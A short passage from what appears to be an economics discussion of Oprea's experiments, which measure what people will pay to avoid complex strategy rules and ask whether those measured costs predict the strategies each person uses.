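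A modeller can avoid this problem by measuring prices in one experiment and using them, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another. But the measured prices are far from a complete complexity function. The number of states accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in a typical person's prices across rules, after controlling for the rules' other features, and the same feature raises some people's prices much more than others'. Oprea therefore recommends experiments that measure each person's costs and then check whether they predict which strategies that person uses.
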